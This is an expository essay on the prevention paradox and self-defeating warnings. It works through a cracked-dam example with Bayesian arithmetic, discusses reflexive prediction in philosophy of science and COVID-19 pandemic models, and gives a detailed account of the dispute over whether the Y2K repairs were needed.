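# The prevention paradox and self-defeating warnings about emerging threats

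## The prevention paradox and the ideas it is confused with

The prevention paradox is the mistake of treating a prevented harm as evidence that the threat was never serious. Suppose an engineer finds a crack in an old dam and warns the town below that the wall may burst in a wet winter. The town council pays for repairs, and the dam holds for the next ten winters, several of them wet. A councillor then points out that the town spent two million pounds repairing a dam that never burst, and concludes that the engineer exaggerated.

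The councillor may be right about the engineer, but the quiet winters do not show it. Only the repaired dam went through those ten winters, and his conclusion is about the unrepaired one. He saw no harm after the precautions and concluded that there would have been none without them, which needs separate evidence. Most disputes about a heeded warning are about this counterfactual, which here is what would have happened if the council had left the wall alone. Strictly, the name "prevention paradox" fits only if the repairs did prevent a burst. If the old wall would have stood anyway, the councillor's conclusion is true, but his reasoning is just as bad.

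### Rose's prevention paradox

The phrase has an older meaning in epidemiology, which goes back to Geoffrey Rose of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. In *Strategy of prevention*, Rose (1981) concluded from heart disease that a measure that greatly benefits a population can offer little to each person in it. *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine*, a Trust the Evidence newsletter article on Rose's work, cites a meta-analysis (a pooling of several studies) of statins as primary prevention, which found that 138 people have to take the drug for five years to prevent one death. On average, each person's risk of dying in those years falls by about 0.7 percentage points, a small benefit for five years of tablets. Across 1.38 million such people, the same rate would mean 10,000 deaths prevented.

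Doctors cannot solve the problem by treating only the people at highest risk, because there are too few of them. Older mothers are more likely to have a child with Down syndrome, but where most women have their children young, younger mothers have most of the children with the condition because they have most of the children. In Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John explains that the paradox seems odd because a policy can be excellent for a population but have little value for any one member of it.

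Nobody in Rose's example has made a mistake, since a man who hears the figure of 138 and declines the tablets understands his position. The councillor, by contrast, is wrong about a cause. Writers still confuse the two ideas, perhaps because prevention lacks public support in both cases. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking*, a 2020 article, uses Rose's name for people's resentment of measures whose benefits they cannot see. But Rose's difficulty would remain even if everyone could see the benefit exactly, because the benefit to each person is small.

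### The meaning that spread with COVID-19

Christian Drosten, director of the Institute of Virology at the Charité hospital in Berlin, brought the newer meaning to a large audience. He had worked on coronaviruses for 17 years, and the pandemic still surprised him, according to Pulitzer Center's *How the Pandemic Made This Virologist an Unlikely Cult Figure* (2020). In an April 2020 interview with the Guardian, he used "prevention paradox" to describe people questioning the restrictions because the predicted spread had not occurred. He said many of them saw him as the villain who was crippling the economy.

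By September he was making the causal claim in a form that others could check. "Germany has done nothing better than other countries, it just acted earlier," he said in the World Health Summit's *COVID-19 and Global Health* (2020). Researchers can compare Germany with countries that responded to the same virus later. Those countries also differ in age, housing, travel and hospitals, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it is much better evidence than Germany's mild outbreak alone.

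Some writers prefer to call this misreading the "preparedness paradox" and reserve "prevention paradox" for Rose's idea. General Omar Bradley used "preparedness paradox" in an unrelated sense in 1949, when he told a congressional subcommittee that military planners could bankrupt the country by spending too much on the army or leave the army unfit for its missions by spending too little.

*The Prophet's Paradox*, an April 2025 post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, added a third name and shifted attention to the person who gives the warning: "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." Tabarrok observes that the captain of the Titanic is blamed for hitting the iceberg but would have got little credit for missing it. Tabarrok had met the problem himself when a critic of one of his papers cited the 1980s warnings about ozone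 and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never happened. He replied that the treaty limiting ozone-depleting chemicals was one of the reasons it never happened.

Tabarrok also argues that if politicians are rewarded for dealing with emergencies and not for avoiding them, they will plan accordingly. He cites the British COVID-19 inquiry, which found in 2024 that planners had concentrated on the impact of a disease and not on preventing its spread. The finding fits his account, but it would fit equally well if the planners had simply believed that nobody could stop a respiratory virus. How the public actually assigns credit and blame has to be tested by experiment. His formula also fails to rule out a prophet whom everyone believed but who was wrong, since that prophet gets no credit afterwards either and can claim the prophet's paradox just as easily.

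### Warnings that defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton described the underlying mechanism in 1936, in a paper on the unanticipated consequences of social action. A public prediction can change what people do, and so prove false. Econlib, an online economics library, illustrates this with the twentieth-century warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation, which helped to spur the advances in farming that made starvation less likely. (How far the warnings helped is, of course, another counterfactual.)

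Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is mostly about the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself come true. In his example, set in 1932, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent leads depositors to queue for their savings, and by the next day the bank has failed. In a footnote he named the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the predicted event does not occur. Neither kind exists in astronomy, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Natural hazards are an intermediate case, because a forecast cannot change a hurricane's path, but predicting a thousand deaths may lead people to evacuate the coast in time to avoid them.

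Merton also noticed that whoever spread the rumour about the bank could point to its collapse as proof of having been right from the start. That leaves out what people did after hearing the rumour. The councillor likewise leaves out what people did after hearing the engineer's warning when he points to the standing dam as proof that the engineer was wrong.

A self-defeating warning is therefore different from the prevention paradox. The warning defeats itself when it causes the action that stops the predicted harm. The paradox is a mistake that people may then make about the warning, though the town could instead thank the engineer. Harm can also be prevented without a warning. If the council had strengthened the wall to carry a road, the repair might have saved the town without anyone having predicted the harm. Harel (2026) similarly insists, in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*,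 that people must be reacting to what the prediction claims, not merely to its publication.

Philosophers of science took up the subject because they were worried about testing theories. In Roger Buck's 1963 example, which Harel quotes as the classic illustration, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe him and plant other crops, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise. Buck calls a prediction "reflexive" only if keeping it private would have changed whether it came true, and only if people believed it and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it. He also required something abnormal or unexpected in how the prediction spread or in its effects. The economist's prediction meets this condition because he was trying to describe the market, whereas an engineer who reports a crack hopes that someone will repair it.

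*A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) sorts reflexive predictions by strength. A prediction is strongly reflexive if publishing it is enough to switch it from true to false or from false to true, and weakly reflexive if publishing it only changes the probability of the event. Most warnings of disaster are weakly reflexive, because the precautions they prompt make the disaster less likely without ruling it out.

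Kopec cares about the difference because it affects what we can learn from an outcome. If publication guarantees that the event will not occur, its absence is no evidence for or against the theory behind the prediction, since the event would have been absent either way. With a weakly reflexive prediction, the outcome can count for the theory, against it, or neither, depending on how people respond. Kopec shows this with toy elections. In one, an analyst thinks that voter A supports candidate X, and so predicts that X will win. A hears the prediction and announces her vote first. If she supports X, the other two voters toss coins. If she does not, both vote for X. X is therefore certain to win if the analyst was wrong about A, but has only a three-in-four chance if he was right, so X's victory counts slightly against his theory. To judge a theory by what happens after a warning, one therefore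 has to know how people reacted, not just that they did.

### Forecasts with and without an "if"

Much of the trouble comes from how the forecast is worded. "The dam will burst by spring" is unconditional, so it is false if the dam is still standing when spring comes, whatever the reason. "If nobody repairs it, the dam will burst by spring" is conditional and applies only if the dam goes unrepaired. Since the council did repair the dam, its survival does not refute the conditional forecast.

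The engineer who left out the "if" may still have understood the crack correctly. His mistake was assuming that the council would do nothing. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, Adolf Grünbaum used the term "spurious disconfirmation" for the result of self-frustrating predictions, in which a theory appears to have failed a test because the people it described changed the test's conditions.

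Because the forecast is conditional, a quiet outcome after people take precautions neither refutes nor confirms it, so an alarmist can use the condition to avoid being proved wrong for as long as the precautions continue. (How far a quiet outcome should change anyone's confidence is a question of probability.) The condition also has to be read sensibly. If the council had only painted over the crack, somebody would have done something, but ten safe winters would still count heavily against the engineer, because paint does not hold back water. He has to mean that the dam will burst unless someone strengthens it enough to matter. His defenders therefore have to show that the town took precautions and that those precautions could have prevented a burst.

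### Four outcomes that look alike

From the town below, a dam that has not burst looks the same whatever the reason. There are at least four possibilities.

| Outcome | What happened at the dam | What would have happened without repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | A flood came that only the repaired wall could hold | The wall bursts |
| False alarm | The crack was shallow and the old wall was sound | The wall stands |
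| Near miss by luck | The builders botched the repair, and the one great storm passed to the north | The wall stands, thanks to the same storm track |
| Harm delayed | The repair slowed a leak under the foundations, and the leak continues | The wall bursts sooner |

A false alarm and a near miss are easy to confuse because the old wall would have held in both cases. They differ in how likely the harm was. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred, or would have been mild, even without precautions, because the hazard was slight. In a near miss, the town was safe only through luck, such as a favorable storm track. A town that mistakes a near miss for a false alarm will skip the next repair. Mistaking it for a prevented harm is no safer, because the town will then trust a botched repair.

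Delay causes a different problem, because the verdict keeps changing. After ten years the repair looks like a success (or a waste), and after thirty it may look like a failure. Meanwhile, people get used to the absence of disaster. Those who live behind levees, the banks that keep a river off nearby land, can come to think of that land as free from floods and build on it, so a flood does more damage when it does come. Real cases also mix the four, since a warning may be right about one part of a threat and exaggerated about another.

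The right-hand column of the table contains only counterfactuals, which nobody can observe. Harel therefore objects to basing a definition on them and proposes checking whether the theory's predictions about the same quantity came true before people began acting on them and failed afterwards. That could work well for wheat prices, because there is a new harvest every year. But a dam can burst only once, so it provides no such series of outcomes, and few disasters do. The usual substitute is a comparison with a similar case that had less protection, such as another dam with the same crack whose owners did nothing about it.

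### Judging the decision

The repair can be judged ex ante, by whether it was sensible given what the council knew when it paid, or ex post, by how things turned out. Suppose the engineer estimated, on good evidence, that the chance of a burst over ten years was one in twenty and that the damage would be £100 million. The expected loss was then £5 million, two and a half times the price of the repair, so the council was right to pay.

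Suppose twenty towns face the same choice. Together they spend £40 million and save £100 million on average, yet in about nineteen of them the old dam would have stood. A councillor in any of those nineteen could truthfully say that the repair changed nothing, but that would not show that the council decided badly. This is the same arithmetic that Rose applied to patients, and it is one way his paradox can contribute to the newer one. The ex ante standard can also count against people who give warnings. An engineer who raised the alarm on a hunch, without ever inspecting the wall, deserves no credit for judgement, even if the dam bursts the next day.

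Three warnings from recent history had quiet outcomes for different reasons. Before 1 January 2000, firms and governments spent heavily on repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and the date passed with few serious failures. From 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the worst of the predicted harm did not occur. In 2009, the World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic and governments ordered vaccine in bulk, but the virus was milder than many had feared.

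## What follows when a predicted disaster does not happen

When a predicted disaster does not happen, that is evidence against the threat, but its strength depends on how much the precautions reduced the risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, measures this strength by comparing how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which Kopec uses to analyse predictions that change their own outcomes. A ratio above one supports the claim, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of one leaves its probability unchanged.

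### Ten quiet winters in numbers

Take the cracked dam again, and suppose that the crack is either dangerous or harmless. Let p be the chance that a dangerous crack bursts the wall within ten years if nobody repairs it, and let e be the share of that chance which the repair removes. After the repair, the chance of a burst is p(1 − e), so the chance of ten quiet years is 1 − p(1 − e). Assume for now that a wall with a harmless crack never bursts, which makes ten quiet years certain. The likelihood ratio is then 1 − p(1 − e) divided by 1, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

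odds of a dangerous crack after ten quiet years = odds beforehand × (1 − p(1 − e))

Suppose the council started at 50%, or odds of one to one, and p is 0.9. If it did nothing, e is 0 and the multiplier is 0.1. The odds fall to 0.1 to one, a probability of 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. The same steps for a poor repair and a good one give the other two rows.

| Share of the risk that the repair removes (e) | Chance of a burst if the crack is dangerous | Multiplier | Probability of a dangerous crack after ten quiet years |
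|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 90% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 4.5% | 0.955 | 49% |

The councillor reasons as if the first row of the table applied. If the repair was good, the last row applies, and the ten quiet winters should have changed his estimate by about one percentage point. He might reply that the builders were incompetent and the repair was worthless. If so, the quiet winters are strong evidence for his view. He and the engineer can therefore agree about the weather, the wall and the cost, and still draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about e, the effectiveness of the repair. Many disputes about whether a threat was real stem partly from disagreement about how well the precautions worked.

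The multiplier can never be greater than one, so the engineer cannot cite the quiet winters as support for his warning. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on probability, illustrates the mistake with Earl Warren, later chief justice of the United States. In February 1942 Warren told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it convinced him that saboteurs were waiting to act. A secret network might well have waited, but without a network there would certainly have been no sabotage by one, so the absence of sabotage made a network less likely.

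Some readers of the essay defended Warren, writing that he may have had secret intelligence and that the quiet did at least favour a disciplined network over a disorganised one. The second point is correct, and it helps to explain why both sides of these disputes feel vindicated. Suppose the council thinks its builders' repair is equally likely to be perfect or useless. Before the ten winters, it gives a 50% chance to a harmless crack, 25% to a dangerous crack with a perfect repair and 25% to a dangerous crack with a useless repair. After ten quiet winters, the figures are about 65%, 32% and 3%. "The repair saved us" and "there was nothing to be saved from" have both become more likely, by the same proportion. The chance of a dangerous crack with a useless repair has fallen so far that the total for a dangerous crack has dropped from 50% to 35%.

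All this assumes that a harmless crack never leads to a burst and that the council knows what was done to the wall. Suppose instead that an outsider doesn't know which walls were repaired, and that owners repair only the dangerous ones. A neglected wall with a harmless crack might have a 6% chance of bursting from old age, against 4.5% for a wall with a dangerous crack after a good repair. For that outsider, ten years without a burst would be very slight evidence that the crack was dangerous. Kopec found this kind of reversal in his toy elections. It depends on people reacting differently when the theory is true than when it is false.

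### Evidence that the precaution worked

Someone who says a precaution worked is claiming that there was a real threat and that the precaution removed it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a case where the first claim is false. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink, the assassin never adds the poison, and the intended victim survives. One formal definition of causation counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because with poison and no antidote the victim would have died. That seems wrong, so the paper ranks situations by how normal they are, which prevents anyone from crediting the antidote by imagining an abnormal poisoning. This approach also denies that the assassin's restraint caused the survival, which some readers may find odd. Similarly, an engineer who says that repairing a crack saved a dam needs evidence that the crack was a real threat, and a description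 of how terrible a burst would have been doesn't provide it.

The most direct evidence comes from testing before the disaster is due. As *How To Prove Prevention Works* (2024) points out, programmers understood the Y2K fault completely and could simulate the change of date, and some systems did crash. But a test that finds a fault does not show how much harm the fault would have done. A thousand wrong dates might stop a power station or might all be on letterheads, and the count would be the same. The people who count the faults may also earn their living from it. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster* describes a colleague in technical support at an internet provider before 2000 who had a profitable sideline as a Y2K consultant. The writer never found out what the man actually did. That is only one anecdote, but it is a reason to ask for a sample of the faults as well as the total.

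Comparisons with less-protected places or periods give a better indication of what would have happened without prevention. *How To Prove Prevention Works* gives the example of measles, which declines sharply in each country that introduces the vaccine and returns when fewer people take it. Countries differ in many ways, but it is hard to think of another cause that would appear whenever a country introduces the vaccine and disappear when vaccination falls.

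Comparing a place that took precautions with one that did not can mislead if the protection spills over. Suppose two towns find identical cracks in their dams. One ignores its crack, while the other's engineers hold back floodwater upstream of both dams. Both dams hold, and a councillor says that the first town got the same result without spending anything. Similarly, Italy had few Y2K problems after relatively little preparation, but foreign suppliers may already have repaired the software it used. A useful precaution can also look useless when people in the comparison group take precautions that nobody measures, such as choosing to stay at home in a region without a lockdown.

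Because few precautions are perfect, the failures that occur despite them can help show whether a danger was real. Suppose a hundred towns had dams with the same kind of crack and made the same good repair, that the cracks were either all dangerous or all harmless, and that storms struck each town independently. If the cracks were dangerous, four or five of the repaired dams should burst within ten years anyway. The chance that none would is 0.955 to the power of 100, or about 1%. A perfect record in all hundred towns would therefore cut the probability of danger from 50% to about 1%, even though a perfect record in one town barely changed it.

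If a few walls do burst, their number and severity are hard to interpret. Owners repair the worst cracks first, so the remaining failures may be minor ones that nobody thought worth fixing, and these will make the whole threat look minor. Some old walls also burst every decade for unrelated reasons. If the person who gave the warning attributes those bursts to the threat without checking how many walls burst in an ordinary decade, the warning will always seem confirmed.

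People most easily notice a trend that reverses after a measure is introduced, but this is weak evidence that the measure worked unless the reversal is repeated or closely matches the measure's timing. Governments tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and problems at their worst often improve anyway. If people change their behaviour before the government orders them to, the trend may reverse too early for the order to have caused it, though the warning that prompted the order may still have done so. A measure that works slowly will also look like a failure for years.

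The last kind of evidence is a causal model that has passed tests. Atmospheric scientists have used such models to simulate an ozone layer without the treaty that protected it. Researchers can test a model against past events and then against events after its publication, which they could not have fitted it to. But all these tests use data from a world that took the precaution, while the model is used to simulate a world without it, where people, machines or the atmosphere may behave in ways that no test covered.

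These five kinds of evidence can be wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a large amount of any one kind. Scientists used such agreement to answer the tobacco industry, which argued for decades that the link between smoking and lung cancer was mere correlation. Any rival explanation had to account for why the risk rose with the number of cigarettes and the years of smoking, differed between filtered and unfiltered cigarettes, and fell after people quit.

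### Pandemic models that changed the pandemic

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London published a forecast that became the best-known recent case of a model changing the outcome it predicted. The model, CovidSim, simulated the virus spreading through contacts between individual people in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. One graph showed that under several policies of mild restriction, demand for critical care beds would far exceed the number Britain could provide. The report concluded that suppressing the epidemic was the only viable strategy.

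van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, trace three routes by which the model may have changed the epidemic. The first was through scientific advisers. The government's advisory group had been offering ministers a range of options, but two days after discussing the Imperial paper it recommended closing schools immediately. The second was through ministers, who abandoned their milder strategy on the day the report came out and adopted nearly all of its recommended measures within days. The third was through members of the public, who may have seen the projections and cut their contacts without waiting for instructions. The paper calls this third route more speculative, and rightly, because people were also reading about hospitals in Italy and rising case numbers at home. Nobody has a clean way to separate the fear caused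 by a graph from the fear caused by the news.

Deaths then came in below the number projected if Britain took no strict measures, and critics called the model too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that the high figure was a projection, their word for a conditional forecast, and that its condition no longer held once the government imposed strict measures. The fair test is to compare the actual epidemic with the scenario closest to the policy Britain followed. In these terms, the warning may have defeated itself without affecting the projection's accuracy.

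This is a good defence against the crudest criticism, but it does not show that the high figure was right. The Imperial scenarios varied government policy but left out what people would do on their own. Studies found that people in many places reduced their contacts before any order took effect, so even without a lockdown, not everybody in Britain would have carried on as normal while the hospitals filled. Friedman and colleagues, whose evaluation of COVID-19 models the paper discusses, found that models of this type tended to overestimate transmission in their reference forecasts because they left out such voluntary changes. Subtracting actual deaths from the reference figure therefore overstates the lockdown's effect, because it includes deaths that frightened people would have prevented anyway by reducing their contacts.

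*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends modellers against Vikram Patel of Harvard, who complained that their predictions of "mountains of dead bodies" rested on unacknowledged assumptions. The paper replies that good models did state their assumptions and that the huge totals were worst cases with no intervention. But it concedes that modellers could perhaps have said outright that the worst case would never occur in practice. This matters because a forecast that depends on a condition that will never be met cannot be refuted and is a poor guide to what a precaution achieves.

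People's reactions to a model's projections can also change the behavior its parameters describe. CovidSim's results were especially sensitive to a parameter for how much social distancing reduces contacts. How carefully people keep their distance depends on how worried they are, and the projections may have worried them. Even a rule allowing only one visitor at a time lets people see the same friend every week or a different friend every night, and the epidemic will differ between the two cases.

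Researchers can still check conditional projections against what happened for as long as the conditions hold. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has gathered projections from several teams since December 2020, each tied to a defined scenario. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants made their assumptions wrong. Within those periods, a combination of the models was consistently more reliable than any single one. Some models would do badly on this kind of test. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of case-forecasting models failed to beat the assumption that case numbers would stay the same. *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* cites a better result from an earlier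 American evaluation, in which half of 23 models beat a naive baseline. Forecasting next month's cases is a different task from estimating the effect of a lockdown, and a model might be bad at the first and tolerable at the second. But its developers would have to show that, because a poor forecasting record gives no reason to trust the model's estimate of what would have happened without the lockdown.

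The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought modellers could not avoid the problem by accounting for people's reactions in the forecast itself. He argued in 1928 that businesses would adjust to a published forecast and make it false, then adjust to the corrected forecast, and so on without end (van Basshuysen, *Performative Power in Science*). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) traces the history of Herbert Simon's later argument that there are stable points at which a forecast accurately predicts the outcome it causes.

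Simon's argument works only if the response changes smoothly with the forecast, but a council's response may jump. Suppose the council repairs the dam only if the forecast risk is above 10%. A forecast of 90% leads to a repair, which lowers the actual risk to 4.5%, while a forecast of 4.5% leads to no repair, which leaves the actual risk at 90%. No single number the engineer could publish would be correct, which fits Harel's conclusion that people's reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. The engineer can avoid this problem by publishing two numbers, 90% without the repair and 4.5% with it, which can both be correct whatever the council decides.

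### The charge that no warning could ever be wrong

An obvious complaint about conditional forecasts is that the warner can claim to be right whatever happens, because if the disaster does not come, the warner can say the precautions worked. Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, also worried about predictions that influence the predicted event. Lowe (2018) notes in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* that Popper called this the "Oedipus effect" and considered whether it endangered objective prediction in social matters.

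Some people claim to have prevented a disaster without good grounds. Doomsday cults have survived failed prophecies by announcing that their members' faith saved the world. In an episode of The Simpsons, Lisa mocks her father's reasoning by claiming that a rock keeps tigers away because there are none around. The absence of tigers doesn't show that the rock works, just as the absence of a flood doesn't by itself show that repairing a dam prevented one. The claim about the rock is weaker, though, because nobody can say how a rock would repel a tiger, and there was no reason to expect tigers nearby in the first place.

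So a warner who wants to escape the charge cannot use the absence of a disaster as evidence. The engineer must be able to explain how the crack would have burst the wall and how the repair prevents this. He must also name something observable that would have been different if the crack had been harmless. Samples drilled from the wall would suffice if he said beforehand what sound concrete would look like and would have withdrawn the warning on finding it. Records of similar walls that nobody repaired would also suffice. The cult has no such evidence, because the only observable effect its members can claim for their faith is that the world still exists.

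He must also stand by his own estimate of e. Suppose he said before the vote that a cheap patch would remove only 30% of the risk, and the council bought the patch. By his own figures, his warning should fall from 50% to 27% after ten quiet winters. If he now says the patch was excellent, he needs new evidence, such as an inspection of the wall. Without it he is choosing e to fit the result, and he could defend any warning that way. Likewise, the councillor cannot call the repair worthless after the fact just to make the quiet winters count for more.

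A related dispute is whether a warning deserves credit for its influence. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that a pandemic model can succeed by changing the epidemic as well as by predicting it. They compare the modeller to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and starts exercising. If the patient reforms and lives, nobody calls the doctor incompetent for failing to prove that the patient would otherwise have died. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard object that influence is never a legitimate purpose for a model. They argue that elected governments need models to weigh costs against benefits, and that a scientist who builds a model to bring about a certain result has already decided which result is best. Van Basshuysen and colleagues had tried to forestall this objection by counting influence only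 when judging a finished model, never when building one.

That safeguard addresses the worry about manipulation better than the worry about evidence. The doctor's advice is credible because researchers counted heart attacks among thousands of other patients who kept smoking. Without those patients, we would know only that she frightened a man into better habits, which she could also have done with a false diagnosis. People may have reason to be grateful for a warning that changed behavior, but the change isn't evidence that the warning was true.

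Some warners will be unable to supply any of this evidence through no fault of their own. The threat may be new, with no past cases to test a model on, and everyone may have taken the same precaution, leaving no less-protected group for comparison. Their warnings have then been neither refuted nor vindicated. If the engineer has no samples from the wall and no neighbouring dam for comparison, the council should find his warning about as credible after a sound repair and ten winters without a failure as it did on the day he gave it.

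## Y2K and the dispute over whether the repairs were needed

Well-informed people still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs were needed. Y2K ought to be easier to judge than the dam, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, and some countries did far less repair work than others. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, believes that the repairs averted serious failures, while John Quiggin, an Australian economist, believes that most of the spending achieved nothing. Both had a stake in the answer. Thomas led the Y2K services of the consulting firm Deloitte for several years in the 1990s and later acted as the final auditor of the Y2K programme at Britain's air traffic control service. Quiggin wrote newspaper articles in 1999 dismissing the alarm, including "Panic merchants owe us a bottle" on 30 December.

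### The fault and its repairs

In the 1960s computer storage was so expensive that programmers saved space by leaving the century out of dates. That works until a calculation spans two centuries. For a child born in 1995, a program that subtracted the year of birth from the current year correctly calculated the child's age as 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, but a year later it calculated 00 − 95 = −95 instead of 5. Depending on how the programmer had written it, the program might stop, reject the record, or drop the minus sign and carry on. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin that calculated the age of someone born in 1995 as 95 and so denied the parents a state subsidy for families.

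Date comparisons also went wrong, because 00 is smaller than 99. A bank card that expired in 2000 appeared to have expired in 1900, so some shops' machines rejected valid cards years before the new century.

Chips inside machinery were harder to check than office software. Most programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate factory equipment, also stored two-digit years. Some ordinary PCs had faulty clocks as well. In Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history*, Peter de Jager, whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" brought the problem to wide attention, recalls setting his own computer's clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and switching the machine off. When he turned it on again ten minutes later, it showed the year as 1984.

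Leap years were a separate problem. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year. Programmers who knew only the rule about 4 got 2000 right, but those who also knew the exception for 100, and not the one for 400, got it wrong.

The most thorough repair was date expansion, which meant rewriting every year with four digits in the programs, their stored data and every other system that exchanged dates with them. Windowing was cheaper. It kept the two-digit years but changed how the program read them, so that, for example, 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. The child's age then comes out as 2000 − 1995 = 5. But windowing fails once dates run past the end of the window, and two connected systems with different windows can read the same two digits as different years. Many firms instead bought new systems, which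 suppliers liked to recommend because they earned more from them. The crudest remedy was to set a machine's clock back to an earlier year to postpone the problem.

### What the repairs cost

The usual estimate is that the world spent $300–500 billion on Y2K. Thomas repeats it but warns that it is "not well evidenced", and its origins support his warning. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes the $500 billion figure to a Newsweek journalist and also cites lower estimates from two market research firms, Gartner and IDC. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), written for the US Commerce Department, estimates American spending. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes under United Nations auspices, gave a figure for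 private organisations only.

| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Campbell | United States | about $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

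The highest figure for repair costs in the United States is more than twice the lowest. Many organisations estimated their costs by counting lines of code, often at a dollar a line. The Cooperation Center reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996 but that the price fell to a few pennies as automated tools improved, so a dollar a line would overstate the cost of the later work.

It is also unclear how much of the money was extra. Some firms replaced systems they would have replaced a few years later anyway, and much of the spending came out of existing computing budgets. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites the $500 billion as an upper limit. He suspects that the official Australian total of A$12 billion is too high, because the federal government had allocated only A$530 million to repairing its own systems. If the totals are inflated, less money was wasted than they imply.

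### What the tests caught

Thomas relies mainly on faults that engineers found before they could do harm. In 1997 Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. The Ministry of Defence found that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired back at an attacker. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down because they could not recognise the date.

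Some of these stories have better sources than others. Chrysler's chairman described the factory test himself, and The Times reported the missile fault. Thomas cites only a website for the reactor story, and he doesn't name the plant or the utility. He also says BP thought an error on its oil platforms justified its whole Y2K programme, but he heard this from his own consultants, who had found the error.

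Even if the Swedish story is true, the reactor responded safely. Quiggin points out that engineers design critical machinery to go into its safest state when something fails, just as level crossing gates close when they lose power. If several reactors had shared the fault, Sweden might have lost a lot of electricity on a winter night, but nothing in the test suggests there would have been a nuclear accident.

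Kraft, the food company, provides more useful evidence because it counted working devices as well as faulty ones. It tested 832 controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three, had faults. Kraft treated all 832 as critical because it would have to destroy any food it could not be sure had cooked properly. Both sides can use these numbers. Three faulty controllers could have ruined a lot of food, and nobody could tell which three without checking. But only 0.4% of the controllers were faulty, while a British government brochure was telling firms that about 5% of embedded systems failed tests, and 50–80% of the more sophisticated ones.

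Later tests were even more reassuring. The Senate committee says that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts projected a failure rate of 2–3% for embedded chips, and that by the last quarter of 1999 test results pointed to 0.001%. The later rate is at least two thousand times lower. Chips that did fail often did little harm. The Cooperation Center says that in electricity and telecommunications, "failure" often meant that managers would get incorrect information while the service continued. The Center complains that people too seldom asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

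Testing therefore showed that the frightening predictions about machinery were mostly a false alarm. But programmers found thousands of date faults in business software, and the Center, which was not alarmist about chips, thought many financial systems would have stopped working completely without repairs.

### What failed anyway

Thomas lists more than thirty problems that appeared after midnight. Most are comic, such as a video shop in New York State billing a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for a hundred years. The first is an alarming claim that 15 nuclear reactors shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the official reports do not support it. His source is a wire story that has since disappeared from the web.

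The Senate committee drew on both government and news reports. It listed minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants, apparently American, problems with non-critical computers at two Spanish stations, and several faults at Japanese nuclear sites. The most serious entry was a failure at a Ukrainian plant that cut power generation by 45%. The committee listed no reactor shutdowns, and the Cooperation Center found no serious disruption of critical services in any country. Someone may have mistaken a count of reactors with glitches for a count of shutdowns, but this is a guess.

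PathLAN, a pathology system used by nine British hospitals, did much more harm. Laboratories calculate the mother's age from her date of birth when they interpret a screening test for Down's syndrome. PathLAN had done this correctly for ten years, but from January 2000 it got the age wrong. More than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results, and the laboratories told women at high risk that they needed no further testing. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusually high number of babies were being born with the condition.

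The repairs caused some failures. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In Australia, a utility company that had hurriedly replaced its computer system could no longer issue accurate bills and ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. (Thomas was an expert witness in the court case.) Defenders of the programme should include such losses when they assess it.

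### Fixing on failure

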